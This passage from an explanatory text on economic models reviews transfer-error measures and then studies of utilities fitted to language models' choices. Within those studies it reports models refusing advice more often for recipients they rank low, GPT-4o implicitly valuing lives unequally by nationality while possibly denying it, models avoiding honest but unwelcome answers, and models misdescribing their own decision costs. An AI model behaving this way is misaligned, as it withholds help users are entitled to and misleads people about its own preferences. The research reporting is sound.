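The city also needed to know which plan was best, and a forecast can be wrong about every plan but still put them in the right order. Pathak and Shi compared eight plans in pairs, on each outcome and in each neighbourhood. They couldn't observe outcomes under the plans Boston rejected, so their standard was the model fitted to the new rankings, applied to the actual applicants. The old model ordered the two plans differently from this standard in 5 per cent of comparisons when given the actual applicants, and in 16 per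 cent when given the old list of applicants. The rule, also applied to the old list, did so in 32 per cent. Better population figures might therefore have led Boston to choose a different plan, but the fitted model was still a much better guide than the rule.

### Measuring how well a model transfers

Three forecasts are too few to estimate how large an error to expect in the next one. For that, we need to fit a model in one setting, test it in another and repeat this for many pairs of settings. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) does this and proposes three ways to measure how well a model transfers.

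Let e(A, B) be a model's average error when we fit it to data from setting A and test it on setting B. Then

transfer error = e(A, B)

normalized transfer error = e(A, B) ÷ the lowest error that any of the competing methods achieves when fitted to B itself

transfer deterioration = e(A, B) ÷ e(B, B)

Suppose we fit prospect theory to the prices that people in Zurich put on lotteries, and its predictions of prices in Lima are off by $6. If we refit it to the Lima prices, it is off by $5, and the best method fitted to those prices is off by $4. The transfer error is $6, the normalized transfer error is 6/4 = 1.5, and the transfer deterioration is 6/5 = 1.2.

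Normalizing accounts for some groups being harder to predict than others. If people in Lima differ widely in the prices they give for the same lottery, every method will make large errors there. Transfer deterioration helps us decide whether to collect new data. If it is close to 1, refitting the model in Lima would improve its predictions very little. A value close to 1 doesn't mean the model is good, because a model that is equally bad everywhere also has a transfer deterioration of 1.

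Andrews and colleagues applied these measures to 44 groups of experimental subjects from 14 papers. Thirty of the groups, each from a different country, came from one paper. The subjects had stated the sure sums they considered as good as various lotteries with two possible prizes, as Ann did for her coin toss. The researchers compared expected utility theory and prospect theory with two machine-learning methods, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into sets with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize is above $50, and predicts the average sure sum stated for each set.

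In 38 of the 44 groups of people, both machine-learning methods predicted held-out choices from the same group better than either economic theory did. The margin was small for prospect theory, whose error averaged 1.06 times that of the random forest, and larger for expected utility theory, at 1.21 times.

The order reversed when the researchers fitted each method to one group and tested it on another. Prospect theory's normalized transfer error ran from 1.02 at the 5th percentile to 2.62 at the 95th, while the random forest's ran from 1.02 to 6.42. The two methods were equally good when transfer went well, but the random forest could be much worse when it went badly.

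We can also use these ranges to forecast how a model will do with a new group. If there are n groups, we fit to r of them at a time, and we use the range between the 1 − τ and τ quantiles of the observed errors, then the error for a new group falls within the range with a probability of at least

2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1

Here n is 44, r is 1 and τ is 0.95, which gives about 81 per cent. The guarantee holds only if the new group comes from the same pool as the old ones, though Andrews and colleagues also give weaker guarantees for cases where it doesn't.

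### Why the random forest sometimes failed

Andrews and colleagues tested whether the random forest failed because it is so flexible that it learnt quirks of one group. They used the 30 groups from different countries, nearly all of whom had priced the same 27 lotteries. The people still differed between groups, so if that were the reason, the forest should have failed here too. But the raw transfer errors of the different methods were indistinguishable, and the methods also differed less than before on the other two measures, which is evidence against that explanation.

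The random forest did worse mainly when the lotteries changed. Suppose we know only that Ann priced the coin toss at $40. A decision tree fitted to this one answer predicts $40 for every lottery, including a one-in-four chance of $100, which pays only $25 on average. Expected utility theory with the power curve predicts $16. The theory may be wrong about Ann, but it gives a rule for how her valuation changes with the odds, which cannot be learned from one answer by the tree.

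The data fit this explanation. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the odds varied. When the researchers fitted the methods to one of these groups and tested them on another group, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times that of prospect theory. For all other pairs of groups, it was about 1.4 times. Fitting to three groups at once also narrowed the gap, presumably because the forest was then trained on a wider range of lotteries.

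This is some of the best evidence that a fitted utility function can be more than a summary of past choices. Parameters estimated from one group and then held fixed helped predict how other people would price lotteries that the first group had never seen. Prospect theory also transferred better than its flexible rivals despite its extra parameters, which answers part of the sceptics' complaint about it.

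However, everyone in this test priced lotteries with two prizes, and the researchers fitted one set of parameters to each group. The test therefore shows how well one group's typical attitudes predict another group's prices, but not whether a person's price for a coin toss predicts their bid in an auction or their choice of insurance deductible. The evidence for stable preferences is weakest across different kinds of task like these.

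The method used by Andrews and colleagues doesn't cover new policies either. They point out that the years before and after a reform are unlikely to be interchangeable in the way the method requires. They say it could be extended to a collection of similar reforms, each with a forecast made beforehand and an outcome observed afterwards. Economists would need many more studies like the one in Boston to build such a collection.

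### Combining utility theory with machine learning

Machine learning has kept improving since that comparison. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reports that it can now outperform classic economic models in predicting bargaining outcomes, choices under uncertainty and people's future jobs and wages. The size of the advantage varies a lot, though, and one way to judge it is by a model's completeness:

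completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) ÷ (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)

If the naive rule misses by $10, the model by $6 and the best possible method by $5, the model's completeness is 0.8. A flexible algorithm with enough data can stand in for the best possible method. Liang lists several studies that found economic models to be nearly complete by this standard, including studies of how people price simple lotteries and how often they cooperate in a repeated game.

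Economists can also use completeness to decide how to improve a model. If a model of lottery prices is nearly complete, a better formula based on the prizes and odds won't help much. The economist needs other information, such as the person's age or how the question was worded. If the model is far from complete, a better formula might help. But completeness is measured in one setting, so even a perfect score shows only that the model predicts held-out choices from that setting.

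Economists can also combine the two approaches. In the hybrid models that Liang describes, an algorithm learns the parts of a model that theory does not specify, and the theory determines how those parts produce a choice. For example, an algorithm could learn how Ann's exponent depends on her age, income and past purchases, and expected utility theory could turn the exponent into a price for any lottery. Economists hope to get the accuracy of machine learning without losing the theory's ability to deal with new lotteries.

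The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Training on the choices of artificial shoppers who obeyed GARP improved Aguiar and Kashaev's forecasts of real people's choices. However, Aguiar's forecasts for a new area of choice still depended on other people's answers in that area.

A hybrid model extrapolates only as well as the part that handles the change. Suppose a city fits one to commuters' choices, with a formula for time and cost and an algorithm for everything else, including crowding. The formula determines how the scores should change if the city doubles the fare. But if the trains become more crowded than any in the data, the forecast depends on the algorithm, which may do no better than the random forest did with lotteries that weren't in its training data.

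## Do utilities fitted to language models' choices predict what the models do?

A language model is an AI system that has learnt from text to answer written requests. Researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times, with no memory carried over between conversations, and can change a single sentence while keeping everything else the same. Nobody can do this with people, so language models are well suited to testing whether a utility function that predicts held-out choices also transfers to new contexts. Researchers who say that a model "prefers" something usually mean only that it tends to pick it, which is the behavioural view of preference.

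### Five hundred outcomes and a forced choice

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed pairs of them to 23 language models. Each model had to say which state of the world it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

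They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of picking x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, a language model should pick x 84 per cent of the time.

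This test can easily detect a model that answers at random. No utilities could predict more than about half of such a model's held-out choices, and its choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets produced a cycle. In larger models, the fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that "value systems have already emerged in AIs".

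Some of these values are disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, a · ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. If two countries have an a of 1 and their b's differ by 2.3, ten lives in the country with the lower b are worth one life in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. They say the model may deny any such preference when asked outright.

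The researchers also tested whether the utilities transfer to open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. They checked whether the model named the painting with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so just over 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than picking a painting at random, but a rule like "name the most famous one" might do as well. In both tests, the model only says which outcome it would choose, so the results can't show whether the utilities predict anything else it does.

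### Offering a model what it ranks highly

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do better work for outcomes they rank highly. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in four areas: saving the lives of people of various religions, saving the lives of people of various nationalities, saving the lives of animals, and government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model in every area.

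Some of those choices were easy to predict. The lists included saving one person and saving a thousand people of the same religion, so always picking the larger number would often have predicted the choice. The policies had no such numbers, but the utilities still predicted 92.1 per cent of choices between them.

Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, and reports on technical failures, and to translate passages from Chinese. Each prompt said the work was for a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The prompts came in pairs, one promising an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. For example, one prompt might promise to save 60 giant pandas and the other a single cockroach. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without seeing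 the promised outcomes, and the majority decided which was better or declared a tie.

The table leaves out ties. It also shows four further comparisons that the researchers ran to check the test.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first prompt's work won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urges maximum effort | No urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
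| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| High-ranked outcome | Care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

The high-ranked outcome did not reliably lead to better work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging the model to try harder reliably improved the work in 25 of them, so the models could do better and the judges could tell. Harmful outcomes, such as funding research into biological weapons, led to worse work even after the researchers removed refusals, so the models were taking the sentence about the sponsor into account.

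The result for essays was the same when the models could reason before writing. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably improve prediction either. The high-ranked outcome won 57.3 per cent of the time in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, but according to *do llms have desires*, a post about the study, that advantage came entirely from the policies and seemed to reflect worse work for disliked policies rather than better work for liked ones.

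The judges declared ties in more than half of the 8,400 pairs. Counting ties, even the top of the interval, 53.6 per cent, means that the high-ranked outcome led to better work in only about three more pairs per hundred than to worse work. An effect that small could still exist, but it would be of little use for forecasting.

### Why a ranking might not affect effort

A utility function for outcomes doesn't predict effort without a further assumption about what effort costs. Suppose that careful work raises the chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. It is then worthwhile if

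0.1 × utility of the outcome > cost of careful work

The models did better when urged to try harder, so they hadn't already been doing their best. This rules out the defence that they were maximising the fitted utilities, but showed no difference between working for a cockroach and working for 60 pandas because effort had no downside for them and they did their best for both.

Another explanation is that developers have trained these models to work as hard as the request seems to demand, whoever benefits. A human translator might care far more about pandas than cockroaches but translate equally well for both causes, and work harder only when a client asked. The preference would be real and would affect where the translator donates, but not the quality of the translations. So the models may have preferences despite the null result, but the result does show that these utilities don't predict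 the quality of the work, which matters to anyone worried about a model's hidden loyalties.

The harmful outcomes complicate this explanation, because the models did worse work when it would lead to them. Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, rather than taking them from the models' rankings. If they had included these outcomes when fitting the utilities, the models would presumably have ranked them near the bottom, and the utilities might have predicted the drop in quality. Perhaps utilities predict effort only for outcomes that a model treats as seriously wrong.

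Zhou and Ackerman also couldn't afford to test the most advanced models. Mazeika and colleagues found that choices became more coherent as models grew, but that doesn't show whether the link to effort also grows stronger. And a model may not believe that an essay will save anyone. The post says that the models' written reasoning rarely showed such doubt, but more capable models might be harder to fool.

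### Advice, refusals and reading questions

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that rankings based on models' choices predict some kinds of behaviour very well. They asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between pairs of possible donation recipients, drawn from a set of 72. In separate conversations, they asked the models for advice on which of two recipients a user should donate to. The rankings from the two tasks correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

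This is real transfer, because nobody told the models to act on their preferences and the advice could affect where a user's money goes. But the transfer is narrow, because choosing between two recipients is nearly the same task as advising a user which one to choose, and the advice prompt said that the user understood the decision was subjective.

The rankings also predicted refusals. Models often declined to give advice, so the researchers asked again until they got an answer, up to a hundred times. All five models took more attempts for recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. A user who asked for help choosing between two low-ranked recipients would therefore be more likely to be refused, without knowing why.

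The results were much weaker when the models had to do something other than give advice. Slama and colleagues gave them yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models answered slightly more accurately for recipients they ranked higher, one did the opposite, and two showed no clear pattern. For one of the first two, accuracy and rank correlated at 0.64, but the effect was too small to matter. The model's accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the lowest-ranked recipients to 89.5 per cent for the highest, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

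On longer tasks, in which the models searched the web or looked for security flaws, the recipient made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence of no effect, because the researchers used just ten recipients and could have missed a small effect. They suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences, or that the preferences may be learnt associations that produce consistent rankings but influence little else. The first possibility is more worrying, because overridden preferences could reappear when a request is ambiguous.

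### Choosing a task and then doing it

Many studies ask language models about imaginary outcomes. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for example, compares the principles models state with their choices in more detailed scenarios, and calls those choices revealed preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the detailed scenarios were still hypothetical. They instead had 20 models, up to GPT-5.4, choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose.

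The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models made more coherent choices, as Mazeika and colleagues also found.

What models write when they can choose the topic helps predict which questions they will choose to answer. Wang and colleagues told models to write about anything they liked, then used a language model to create questions that would prompt similar writing. When the models later had to choose between these questions and real ones from Quora, they almost always chose the ones based on free writing.

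This is the best evidence in these studies that models' preferences extend beyond one way of asking, but the difference in the main comparison may be partly due to the questions' style rather than their subject. Language models had written all of the free-time questions and people had written all of the others, and Wang and colleagues found that the models favoured well-written questions. The study doesn't conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's null result, because it measured which tasks the models picked, not how well they did them.

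### Elicited generosity and play in games

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three open-weight models 15 tests of concern for others and for the environment, then had them play three games. Players contribute to a shared fund in one game, pay to prevent a possible loss in another, and draw on a resource that can run out in the third.

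Their utility function gives weight to the player's own earnings, the partner's earnings, the gap between them and the effect on the environment. Suppose that a token paid into the shared fund returns 0.5 tokens to the player and gives 0.8 to the partner. Contributing it costs the player 0.5 tokens. If a is the share of concern that goes to the partner's earnings, and we ignore the gap and the environment, the player should contribute when

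0.8a − 0.5(1 − a) > 0

which means that a has to be above about 0.38. In the tests, all three models had an a of around 0.5, so they should have contributed. In the games, the best-fitting value was close to zero. The models earned more for themselves than the utilities from the tests predicted, even in the last round, when they had no future rounds to plan for.

Utilities fitted to one game did better at predicting choices in another. The researchers gave each model written instructions about what to value, using 23 sets of priorities. They predicted its choices in the second game from the preferences fitted to the first, along with estimates of how often the model made mistakes, repeated its last move or failed to plan ahead. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a benchmark based on the instructed priorities and an assumption of near-perfect play.

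This success is less impressive because each model got the same instruction in every game, such as to care only about the environment, so we would expect it to behave similarly across games. Instructions can keep models in roughly the same order, but the fitted weights still changed a great deal. Among models told to care only about the environment, the average weight on the environment was 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss, 0.88 in the one with the shared fund and only 0.42 in the one about the shared resource.

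### Stated costs and revealed costs

We couldn't separate Lena's beliefs from her preferences using her umbrella rentals alone. With a language model, researchers can try to separate the two by asking for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models and four kinds of medical diagnosis. Each model could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision.

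The researchers then estimated the losses that each model's decisions implied for its possible mistakes and for deferring. Suppose that a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed disease a loss of 5 and deferring a loss of 0.5. If the disease is 20 per cent likely, the expected loss is 0.8 for diagnosing it and 1 for ruling it out, so the model should defer. If deferring had a loss of 0.9, the model should diagnose the disease.

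The costs inferred from decisions matched 61 to 82 per cent of the decisions, depending on the model. The costs the models gave when asked matched only 24 to 60 per cent. The gap was large for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning (82 against 28 per cent at best) but small for Llama 4 Scout (61 against 60).

This comparison favours the revealed costs, because Yamin and colleagues estimated them from the same decisions used to score them. Some models also deferred almost every time in some medical areas, and "always defer" would have matched those decisions too. The result is good evidence that models describe their own decisions badly, but it doesn't show that the revealed costs can predict new ones.

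A harder test used the revealed costs to predict the effect of new instructions. When the researchers told a model which costs to use, the predicted and actual improvements in its decisions correlated at 0.56. When they told it the true probability of disease instead, the correlation was −0.26. This information was meant to change only the model's beliefs, but the models also began to act as if the cost of deferring had risen. Anyone who held the costs fixed, as a structural model requires, would have mispredicted which cases would improve most.

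Even a small change in the question can produce inconsistent answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to judge the most a described person would pay for flights, hotels and apartments, and how much cheaper one option would have to become before the person was indifferent between it and another. If the person would pay up to $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both cost $250, the second should have to become $100 cheaper. The models' answers to the two kinds of question disagreed by large amounts, and averaging repeated answers didn't remove the disagreement. Although these judgements are about somebody else's preferences, a utility function fitted to the first kind of answer will mispredict the second.

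### How far the results bear on people

Zhou and Ackerman's study shows that predicting held-out choices is not enough to establish that utilities predict a model's other behaviour. The utilities that predicted 94.4 per cent of a model's choices barely predicted the quality of its work. The held-out test ruled out random answers, but a model could pass it just by answering the same question consistently. The same argument applies to people, since someone could rank charities very consistently and still work equally hard for all of them.

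Whether people are like this is a separate question. Effort tires people and takes time they could spend on something else, so they have a reason to save it for outcomes they care about. Language models have no obvious reason to save effort, and their developers have trained them to help with almost any request. A model's answers to questions about preferences may also come from text about pandas and cockroaches in its training data, while a person's preference for coffee comes partly from drinking it.

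People's preferences, like language models', often fail to transfer from one context to another, as the sharing games and the Alcoa records showed, though perhaps for different reasons. This makes the human evidence less reassuring than Abels and colleagues' account, in which researchers trust preference tests for people because the scores are reliable and predict behaviour when money is at stake.

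Zhou and Ackerman had no human comparison group, but one would be easy to add. Researchers could ask people to rank a hundred charities, then have them write essays to win money for one from the top or bottom of their list. If people wrote better essays for the charities they ranked highly, that would be evidence that their rankings guide effort in a way that these models' rankings don't. If their essays improved only with urging, that would suggest people have a gap between choices and effort too.
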